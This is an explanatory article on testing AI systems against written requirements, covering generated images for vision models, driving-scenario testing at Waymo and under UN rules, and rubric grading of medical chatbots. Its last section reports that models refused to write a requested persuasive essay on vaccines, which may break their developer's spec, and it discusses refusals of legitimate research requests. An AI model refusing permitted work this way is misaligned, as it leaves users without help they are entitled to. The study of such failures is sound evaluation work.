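In the red-light failures, the light did control the car's lane but was far down the road. The model broke the requirement as written, but few people would want a car to slow down for every red light in sight. The team suggests adding a distance, such as "within 25 metres". REAL builds this kind of revision into development, and the reason for it would have made sense before any test. The figure still needs justification, because a car travelling at 50 km/h that starts to slow down 25 metres before the light has to brake at almost 4 metres per second squared, which is rather hard for a routine stop.

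The green-light failures had a different cause. The team inspected 30 of them, and all 30 showed a vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, so the model was right not to accelerate. The generator had misjudged the distance, and the team points out that even a person would struggle to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5 in a picture.

Some of the generator's training images showed a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, which the precondition allows. The team removed those images, retrained the generator and produced 1,000 new tests. Only one failed, and its image didn't meet the precondition either, so invalid failures fell from 11.3% of tests to 0.1%.

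This shows convincingly that the fault lay with the generator. The requirement still applies when there is a car 20 metres ahead, but the new generator was not trained on any such images, so the tests have probably become easier as well as more accurate. A simulator could provide these images, since it records exactly where each car is.

### How many failures were invalid

The team estimates that invalid failures stayed below 11.5% for every requirement. That figure is a share of all tests, calculated as:

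invalid-failure rate = (1 − m) × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of tests that passed, and m is the share of inspected failures that met the precondition. For the green-light rule, p is 88.7% and m is zero, which gives 11.3%.

A developer deciding whether failed tests justify retraining the model needs a different number, 1 − m, the share of failures that are invalid. For the green-light rule, all the sampled failures were invalid, so the 11.5% ceiling is less reassuring than it sounds. The team inspected failures only for requirements where fewer than 90% of tests had passed. For the other requirements, the rate would be at most about 10% even if every failure were invalid.

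Several of the researchers independently judged 30 failures in each of ten cases, and they disagreed about the precondition in only 1.7% of the images. They found that most failures were valid in every case except the green-light rule, where the generator caused all the inspected failures. That rule is still counted among the 17 of 19 requirements with failures.

Some failures are hard to classify even when the image is fine. One animal requirement was that a model shall label any single animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs as some kind of insect. Three well-known image classifiers failed this 932 times between them, and about a third of the failures were common to all three. In those, the models most often answered "cardoon" or "daisy", and one of the images shows a moth sitting on a daisy. A classifier that answers "daisy" for that image fails the requirement, but it may give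 only one label and has named something in the picture. The failures unique to one model were easier to judge because it called insects ticks, which have eight legs.

### Images that resemble the training data

RBT4DNN can turn a few hundred suitable images into many thousands, but the new images are variations on what the originals contain. If no training image shows a car towing a boat, fine-tuning won't teach the generator to draw one. RBT4DNN's measure of diversity also rewards resemblance, since generated images score well when their mix of glossary terms closely matches the mix in the training images.

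This makes failures more informative than passes. A model that fails on images much like its training data has a problem in familiar conditions, but the tester learns little from a pass about conditions missing from that data, even if the requirement covers them.

Every training image in the driving study came from the CARLA simulator, so test images that resemble the training data also resemble simulator output. The results don't show how well the method would work with photographs of real roads. Those photographs would first need labels for distances and lanes, and any mistakes in the labels would pass into the generator.

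The learned classifiers that decide whether an image matches its precondition are another source of error. They were right 94.5% of the time on average, but did much worse in some cases. For example, on real photographs labelled as showing a person with eyeglasses and wavy hair, they agreed with the labels only 54.6% of the time. The team checked ten photographs where the classifiers and labels disagreed. One showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair, so five of these ten apparent classifier errors were human labelling errors.

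The classifiers seem too strict with generated images. The driving requirement with the lowest match rate was for a car in the leftmost lane and outside an intersection. The team looked at a few of the rejected images and found that all but one clearly met the precondition. The true match rate may therefore be higher than 91.9%, but the team checked too few images to estimate by how much.

### Editing one feature at a time

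SeFaR starts with images on which the tested model already meets the requirement and changes something that shouldn't matter. For the 10-metre rule, an image-editing model changes only the vehicle ahead, by repainting it or replacing it with another type. If the tested model now accelerates, the edit must have caused it, provided the editor altered nothing else.

Experts first arrange the irrelevant features in a tree. For example, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour branches into shades such as black, green and blue. SeFaR tests the broad features first, and a vision-language model then compares each failed image with its original and describes the differences. Another program groups descriptions that mean the same thing, such as "blue" and "dark blue". The next round focuses on the features that appear most often among the failures. The tree can also grow during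 testing. Teal wasn't in the original tree, but the comparisons showed that it caused failures.

Mozumder and colleagues took 100 images that had passed the test and edited each one ten times for each feature. The model failed 39.7% of the tests with a green vehicle ahead, 25.5% with a green truck, 11.3% with a blue vehicle and 10.5% with a truck. The model may associate the colour with a green traffic light, but the experiment doesn't test this. Changing the background never made the model break the 10-metre rule.

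These results are easier for a developer to act on than a list of failed images, because they suggest what to add to the training data. As with other hand-picked tests, the results don't show how often the model fails in use. On average, 16.3% of the tests failed, but that figure excludes most of the broad features for which the first round found no failures.

Editing can also add conditions that are missing from the data. The Mars images contained no dust storms, so the editor added them, and the model then missed big rocks in 2.4% of the edited images. The usefulness of such a test depends on how closely the added storms resemble real Martian ones.

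The method depends on people choosing features that are irrelevant to the requirement. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. If the editor turns the bus into an ordinary car, the rule no longer applies, and any failure is invalid. Even vehicle type may be relevant to the 10-metre rule, because replacing a small car with a truck could change how far away the vehicle's rear end appears to be.

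According to classifiers and a vision-language model, 93.4% of the edited images still met their preconditions. The lowest figure, 71.4%, was for the green-light rule when the editor changed tree density. The team looked at samples, found the road and the objects around it unchanged, and concluded that the classifiers were too strict again.

That conclusion is less secure here, because the team also notes that the green light isn't clearly visible in some of the original images. When the editor changed the whole background, the model passed only 36.3% of the green-light tests. It had accelerated in every original image, so it is sensitive to the scenery, but not accelerating is hardly a failure if nobody can see the green light.

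### Choosing data because the model fails on it

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, start from weaknesses in the test data instead of a written requirement. They borrow the idea that a good test is one that has a good chance of revealing a defect. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as the share of condition pairs that appear in the test set, and decide what kind of defect it could expose.
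2. Apply the measure, and collect new data if the result is below target.
3. Run the model on the new data, and keep the data if the model does worse than before.
4. Repeat with another measure, to expose other kinds of defect.

They tried this on a model that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test images. The labelled conditions didn't include snow, so they added artificial snow, and the model missed 32.6%. They also added noise calculated to make the model mistake other signs for stop signs, which worked in 25.82% of cases. They then altered images to activate combinations of neurons that the original test set had never activated, and the model missed 98.33% of the stop signs in those images.

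Their second model marks railway tracks in images taken from the front of trains and trams. They scored it by how much the areas it marked overlapped with the correct ones. The 1,000 test images showed sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but no fog. When they added artificial fog to all of them, the score fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Random noise in the pixels brought it below 5%.

The search for missing conditions is valuable, and it complements RBT4DNN, which would have had no foggy images to learn from. The third step is much weaker because it rates test data by how far it lowers the model's score, and ruining an image reliably lowers the score. A stop sign covered in so much artificial snow that no driver could read it would count as excellent test data. The 98.33% figure may have the same problem, because Sahu and Carlan don't report whether people could still recognise those signs.

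Sahu and Carlan's process calls for new data from test tracks or real operation, but they altered existing images instead because their resources were limited. They leave open whether such images can replace real ones, and they advise checking that artificially created attacks could occur within the operational design domain.

A precondition would supply the missing check. For example, the requirement could be that if a person can still recognise a stop sign through falling snow, the model shall report a stop sign. The tester would use trials like those of Hu and colleagues to find how much artificial snow people can see through, and would discard every image with more. This would show whether the 32.6% were mostly valid failures or mostly pictures that nobody could read.

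## How do experts build test scenarios for vehicles?

The 10-metre rule applies to a single image, but tests of whole vehicles use scenarios, in which other road users move for several seconds and the system has to respond. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario plus criteria for passing it, so experts have to choose the situations and decide what counts as failure in each.

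### From one sentence to 8,000 runs

Vehicle engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Menzel and colleagues (2018) set out in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The levels come from PEGASUS, a German project on automated motorway driving, and international standards have since adopted them. Here is a car cutting in, at each level:

| Level | Description of the cut-in | Main use |
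|---|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car. | early planning |
| Logical | Gap: 5 to 100 m. Closing speed: 1 to 20 m/s. Lateral speed of the other car: 0.1 to 2 m/s. | technical requirements |
| Concrete | Gap: 25 m. Closing speed: 10 m/s. Lateral speed: 1 m/s. | a single test run |

A lawyer or a driving instructor can read the functional scenario and object to it, but only the concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a test track. Each concrete scenario comes from a logical scenario, which comes from a functional scenario written as a sentence, so engineers can trace a failed run back to the situation it was meant to test.

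The gap in the table has 20 values in steps of 5 metres, and the other two ranges have 20 values each in steps of 1 m/s and 0.1 m/s. Testing every combination takes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 runs. Varying the automated car's own speed over 20 values raises the total to 160,000, and a fifth condition with 20 values, such as how hard the other car brakes once it is in the lane, raises it to 3.2 million. At 20 seconds per run, one computer simulating in real time would need about two years, and the grid still has no rain, bends or lorries. The tester also chooses the step size. Menzel and colleagues point out that a continuous range contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so even 3.2 million runs are only a sample, and how well such a sample covers the ranges is a separate question.

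Engineers also lose part of the original situation when they replace words with numbers. The sentence about the cut-in covers a driver who changes their mind halfway and swerves back, but none of the three ranges does. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, finds the same gap in descriptions of the operational design domain. The wording covers a larger domain than the numbers do, and the review describes this mismatch as a major source of incomplete specifications.

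### Where the situations come from

Experts take some scenarios directly from regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that derived its logical scenarios from this regulation. Rules also help testers set pass criteria, because they define correct driving. They contain much less information about incorrect driving, which is how most dangerous situations begin. For example, a tester can't learn from a law against running red lights how fast drivers go when they run them.

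Crash records show which rules people break and who gets hurt. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty et al., 2022) describes how Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, checks its scenarios against national crash databases. These databases rely on police reports and later investigations, so they contain little about how everyone was moving in the seconds before impact. Some types of collision also go unreported.

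Waymo therefore adds studies that record ordinary people's driving with cameras and other sensors. These also capture near-crashes, which never reach a police database. A European Commission paper from October 2026 used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from one such American study, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

Recorded traffic also supplies realistic numbers for the ranges. Analysts find a cut-in in the recording, read off the gap and the speeds, and assign it to the matching logical scenario. If none matches, they create one. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) sets out this procedure. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) used recorded motorway traffic in this way to produce concrete scenarios for Regulation 157. However, recordings contain very few dangerous situations. Kusano and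 colleagues found real conflicts so rare in Waymo's data that they looked for conditions that might lead to one, such as crowded pavements.

Hazard analysis can identify crash scenarios that haven't happened yet. Waymo's engineers listed road users, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features, and worked through the combinations. They removed those outside the operational design domain and those that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They then considered factors that make a situation harder, including slopes, low sun and objects that block the view. This method doesn't estimate how likely a crash is, and it only covers combinations of the listed items.

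Waymo used all these sources when it expanded from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and central Phoenix. The team kept the suburban scenarios that still applied and dropped those that needed a roundabout, since the new area had none. Its recordings showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in the suburbs, and crowds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco. People on scooters and skateboards passed close and fast 17 times as often. The team added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and someone jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

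### Which crashes count as failures

Some collisions are unavoidable, so "the car shall never collide" is an unsuitable criterion, though it would be easy to check. If another car cuts in 3 metres ahead while the automated car is closing at 20 m/s, nobody could stop in time.

ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, focuses on reasonably foreseeable crashes that a competent and careful driver would prevent. Kusano and colleagues quote two kinds of criterion from the standard. One limits how often hazardous behaviour may occur per hour of driving. The other uses a reference driver, a model of how a good human driver would react, and requires the system to prevent every accident this driver would prevent.

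The reference driver in Regulation 157 takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Its braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

Suppose the automated car is closing at 10 m/s on another car, which cuts in so quickly that it is in the lane almost as soon as a driver would notice. The reference driver would get about 21 metres closer before the speeds matched: 11.5 metres before braking starts, about 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and about 4 metres after that. A collision therefore counts as a failure if the initial gap was 25 metres, but not if it was 15 metres, because the reference driver would also have crashed.

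This lets the tester calculate a boundary, as with the 500-foot limit for the cockpit alarm, and test either side of it with runs at 20 and 25 metres. But the boundary, and therefore how good the automated car has to be, depends on the reaction time chosen for the reference driver. If that driver takes half a second longer to react, the required gap grows to 26 metres, and the collision from 25 metres no longer counts as a failure.

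### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

Kusano and colleagues report how Waymo applied this method before it started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo chose the scenarios, built the reference driver, set the reaction time and ran the tests. Every scenario begins with another road user doing something surprising. The tests don't cover sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately.

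Waymo's reference driver is sober and always has their eyes on the danger. Waymo fitted the driver's reaction time to recordings of real people, so it is shorter when a danger develops quickly. Waymo also sets a shorter reaction time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. Kusano and colleagues don't give the values, so an outsider can't repeat the 21-metre calculation for this driver.

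The standard is also demanding because the model never looks away, as all real drivers sometimes do. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and only the best result counts, although a real driver would have to choose in advance. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk it had to respond to.

The tests used more than 13,000 concrete scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and 52% with a vehicle. That is less than twice the size of the 8,000-run grid for one kind of cut-in, so Waymo picked representative cases. For a car that pulls out of a driveway, the engineers varied whether parked cars hide the driveway. They did not vary the number of lanes further, because a road with five lanes is much like a road with two.

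Waymo's team also favoured scenarios of medium difficulty. If the reference driver always avoids the collision, or never can, the scenario won't separate a good driver from a slightly worse one. To check that the scenarios could detect such differences, the team ran the reference driver at several reaction times and tested whether its collision rate changed significantly. Where it did not, they collected more scenarios of that kind. This check doesn't depend on how well Waymo's own system performs.

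All the scored runs took place in simulation, but many used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track, with human drivers or mannequins standing in for other road users. Engineers could change the recorded speeds and positions to turn a safe manoeuvre into a near-crash. For scenarios that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, they simulated the sensor data as well.

To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. The car sometimes hits its target on the track, so these runs are only feasible with soft targets such as mannequins. Waymo did not run this check on the 52% of scenarios that involve another vehicle.

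Waymo divided the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, the system had to do at least as well as the reference driver on both collisions and likely serious injuries. Checking each group separately prevents a good average from masking poor results in one group. The system met the criterion, but Kusano and colleagues don't publish the collision counts, so readers can't tell whether it passed comfortably or by one collision in some groups.

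Another difficulty with a relative standard is that a system can collide more often without doing much worse against its benchmark. In one group of scenarios with pedestrians, a new software release had more collisions than the previous one because it braked earlier and harder, where the old release had braked lightly and passed close by. The new driving behaviour also changed when the reference driver started to react, so the gap between the release and the reference driver barely changed and the release still passed. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious, which may be right, and made no further changes.

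### Crashes that people don't have

A catalogue of scenarios built from crash records mostly lists human mistakes, such as driving while tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Software doesn't make these mistakes, but it might fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume whom any driver would notice. This could happen on an empty road in daylight, where people rarely crash, so a tester who relies on crash records would have little reason to test there.

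Kusano and colleagues reply that automated cars will share the road for a long time with human drivers, who will keep making the same mistakes. This is a good reason to use human crash data for the behaviour of everyone else on the road. The argument doesn't extend to the automated car's own mistakes, or to new conflicts that its driving causes. For example, a car that brakes unusually hard may get hit from behind, but Waymo's collision count leaves out impacts that affect only the rear of its car. It also leaves out later collisions with third parties after an evasive manoeuvre.

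The preference for medium difficulty makes this problem worse, because an error that only a machine would make is easiest to see in a scenario that any attentive person would handle. Kusano and colleagues argue that adding easy scenarios would not affect the comparison, since the system and the reference driver would have the same outcome. But this assumes that the system handles easy situations as well as a person does, which is one thing a test should establish.

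Their better reply is that the catalogue is only one of several methods. Waymo also runs new software on large amounts of recorded driving, including ordinary situations, and separately tests how well its sensors and software recognise different kinds of road user. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also presents collision avoidance testing as one of several programmes. The objection is therefore weaker against Waymo than against anyone who relies on a scenario catalogue alone, for whom it is a serious problem.

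Waymo also measured how much its catalogue had missed. The team reviewed 419 cases from road testing in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation then showed a collision set off by another road user. The catalogue did not cover 106 (25%) of them. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated. They added scenarios for the missing cases.

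Kusano and colleagues take this as evidence that the catalogue covered most of what happens on the road. It did, but missing one in four is a lot after years of road testing, especially when many of the missing cases involved something as common as leaving a parking space. The figure also comes only from test drives, so it does not measure what the catalogue still lacks for events too rare to occur in them.

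### What the UN rules require

Two parallel UN texts now set the first global rules for how manufacturers should test fully automated cars. They have the same technical requirements but different legal effects. On 24 June 2026, members of the UN's vehicle-regulation forum established one of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. China, the European Union, Japan and the United States were among those in favour, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries still have to put this text into their own law.

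The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

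Under both texts, a manufacturer must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also have a safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling risks, which auditors examine. The application centres on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to Sidley, the manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible, and authorities may require demonstrations, audits or more tests. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious events, since even a good set of tests leaves crash rates on public roads uncertain.

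Autonomous vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. The system may not keep learning by itself while it drives. If it did, the system on the road would soon differ from the one that passed testing.

Passing scenario tests is therefore only part of the evidence. In March 2026 Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This gives manufacturers considerable freedom over the reference driver. A British proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines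 and applies the competent-driver level, with or without a reference driver. The manufacturer would then have to justify the half-second that moved the boundary from 21 to 26 metres, and the authority could question it.

Regulation 185 also has a traceability problem. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, Britain pointed out that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. At the same meeting, Japan proposed work on systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may struggle to find out why such a model made a mistake. GlobalAutoRegs lists both papers as items for the next phase of the rules.

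Some authorities specify more of the scenarios themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes principles for deriving normal, critical and failure scenarios from the operational design domain, and for turning logical scenarios into concrete ones. China has drafted a mandatory national standard that adds uniform test scenarios to the UN approach. It was awaiting approval in June 2026, according to TMTPost's Chinese news report *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布*. In the United States, the federal road-safety agency is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027.

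Uniform scenarios would make manufacturers easier to compare and would stop a company from leaving out situations that its car handles badly. But developers can tune a car to pass every scenario on a published list without making it better at anything else. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the functional and logical scenarios and keeping the concrete values secret until the day of the test.

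## How do experts build test scenarios for language models and agents?

When experts build test scenarios for language models, most of their work is deciding what a good answer must contain. In a driving scenario, the tester can measure the gap between two cars and see whether they collided. But when a parent asks a chatbot about a feverish baby, the answer is several paragraphs long, and two good answers may not share a single sentence.

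### From labels to rubrics

CheckList, an early method for applying software tests to language models, avoided this difficulty because the models it tested gave very short answers. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used it on sentiment models, for example, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The tester lists the abilities that the task needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

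- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" must not come out as negative.
- An invariance test checks, for example, that changing the name of a city doesn't change the label.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline must not make its label more positive.

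These tests exposed failures that average accuracy had hidden. Commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 90% and 100% of tests like the one about the plane. A version of BERT, a research model, scored 92.7% on its held-out test set but failed 84.8% of the same tests. In a trial, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

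Invariance tests still work on today's models, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's typos and word swaps for them. But a free-form answer, such as a page of medical advice, cannot be checked against a fixed label. For these answers, testers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write and a grader checks one at a time, so the grader makes many smaller judgments instead of one hard one.

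### Physicians write the criteria and a model applies them

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used medical test of this kind. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who between them have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. The users in them range from patients to clinicians.

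According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians read example answers, describe what an ideal answer would do, and point out what went wrong. Researchers then turn this feedback into rubric criteria.

The model under test responds to the conversation, and a second model, GPT-4.1, grades the response. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the same rubrics and grader to assess the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. GPT-4.1 checked each criterion in a separate request, so one verdict could not influence another. A typical summary was graded on 12 criteria. About 70% of all criteria described content to include, and the rest described content to avoid. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many.

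### How well graders and physicians agree

To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether answers met the consensus criteria. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always returned "met" would be 77% accurate. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two. A grader that always returned "met" would get about 0.44, and a perfect one would get 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample.

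Physicians agree with each other no more than a model grader agrees with them. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, compared each physician's verdicts with those of colleagues on the same cases and found agreement of 0.672. Gemma-4-31B, which it used as a grader, reached 0.698. A model can evidently stand in for a typical physician here, but physicians' verdicts are not a very consistent standard for testing.

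In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two physicians, and two people who said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in about 35%. The physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict physicians. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Criteria about emergency referrals, where a mistake could be fatal, had the second-highest disagreement rate of seven groups, at 25.8%.

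Scenario writers could reduce these splits a little by adding missing details. The odds of a split more than doubled when a conversation left out information or used ambiguous wording, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. However, Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that the missing details explain only about 3% of the variation. Writers also sometimes leave out information deliberately, because a good answer would ask the user for it.

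The choice of grader affects the scores too. *MeditronFO* used a different grader from OpenAI's to score answers from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and got higher scores than OpenAI had published, even though it ran gpt-oss-120b at a lower reasoning setting. The difference varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grader.

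Models can also write the rubrics, which is much cheaper than paying physicians. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, warns that a poor model-written rubric can do more harm than having no rubric. But rubrics written by human experts are hard to trace to a source. *GAPS* (2025), a competing medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for not recording why one criterion counts for more than another and for not linking its criteria to medical guidelines. A tester who traces a failed answer to a criterion therefore can't find the basis for that criterion. *GAPS* generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines, which makes the criteria traceable, but the survey's warning then applies to them.

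### How a good score can hide a dangerous answer

Criteria carry points, and serious matters carry more of them. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which grades answers in a similar way, weights run from −10 to +10, with the extremes for details that could cost a life. The score is:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks how much ibuprofen to give. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention, and ibuprofen is unsuitable. Here is a possible rubric, applied to two answers:

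| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby now | +10 | no | yes |
| Asks about feeding, breathing, drowsiness and rashes | +7 | yes | no |
| Asks about premature birth and recent vaccinations | +5 | yes | no |
| Explains how to check the temperature again | +5 | yes | no |
| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable | +5 | yes | no |
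| Uses calm, plain language | +4 | yes | yes |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen | −10 | yes | no |
| **Score** | out of 36 | 16 (44%) | 14 (39%) |

The short answer reads, "Don't give ibuprofen. A doctor needs to see your baby now." The long answer recommends the wrong drug and doesn't say the baby needs a doctor, but it scores higher because it gets points for everything else.

Averaging over many conversations hides even more. If 4% of conversations called for an emergency referral worth 10 of 36 points, and a model stopped giving any, its average would fall by only 1.1 points. That is less than the 1.3 points that separate two recent OpenAI models on HealthBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

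| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (the most difficult conversations) | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (only the shared criteria) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (tasks for clinicians) | 60.5 | 64.7 |

These scores are from September 2026 and include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, for example, the correction subtracted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is near the point where noise hides further progress, and recommends the Professional version for comparing the best models.

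The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, even with unlimited time and internet access. About a third of the benchmark's examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise. The physicians' low score probably also means that the rubrics require more than a physician would normally write. A model's score of 64.7 therefore doesn't mean that 35% of its advice is wrong, and it gives little indication of whether the model missed the most important criteria.

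Requiring answers to meet a minimum number of criteria penalises those that cover very little, but it doesn't ensure that an answer meets the most important criteria. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 equally weighted criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases and gave no credit to an answer that met fewer than ten. Eleven models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria but scored 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule. An answer that misses the criterion about emergency care and meets 20 others still gets 52% of the credit, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is. They based the threshold on the average number of criteria that physicians' own answers met. The median was nine, so at least half of those answers would get no credit.

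Mandatory criteria work better when kept out of the average. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately from its weighted total. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to list the failures that are unacceptable however good the overall result is. Developers must fix any that appear in testing and then test again. For the feverish baby, the mandatory criterion would become an ordinary requirement: if a parent reports a temperature of 38 °C or more in a baby under three months old, the model shall tell them to have a doctor see the baby now. A tester can then report how often the model breaks this requirement, and good bedside manner can't offset a failure.

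Models can score much worse when they have to conduct a whole consultation. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has 333 tasks in which the model questions a virtual patient and decides which examinations to order. Clinicians wrote the success criteria for each task. The best of the 31 models tested, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on fewer than 30% of the tasks, although diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%.

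### Testing models against their developers' rules

Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and testers can treat these as requirements documents. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) split three such documents into 118 statements and tested 16 models against them. For each statement, GPT-4.1 generated situations in which the rule would matter and wrote prompts for them. For the rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic", for example, one situation involves a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. Ahmed and colleagues kept 20 prompts per statement, chosen to produce both compliant and non-compliant answers, and checked a small sample by hand.

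Their minimum standard was that a company's model should follow the company's rules when judged by another copy of a model from that company. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Each company's models faced different rules, so the ranking doesn't show whose models behave best. Google's rules were the 2022 rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. The percentages also don't estimate how often users see a violation.

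The individual failures are more useful because some of them expose badly worded requirements. Under one rule in the Model Spec, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but also stick to generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. The judges failed every model that explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, even though CPR might prevent the harm. Following the rule literally would have made the models less helpful to someone in cardiac arrest, so the requirement needs revising.

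In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such defects. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversations, and had language models write requests that bring the two values into conflict. In one request, a user wants to promise their board that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, and asks the model to leave out caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and a program scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of 300,000 requests.

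Three models then judged answers from five OpenAI models against the complete Model Spec. All five answers broke the rules for 0.7% of the requests that the models answered in much the same way, and for 9.7% of those where the answers differed most. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. They found such conflicts in some requests for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Refusing these requests violates the instruction to assume best intentions, and answering them violates the safety rules.

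The inference is not always safe, because models from one company can also share a fault. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the Model Spec, models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and in one of its examples the model helps a tobacco company without raising moral objections. Zhang and colleagues treat the refusals as evidence of tension within the document, but the refusals could just as well mean that the models don't follow it.

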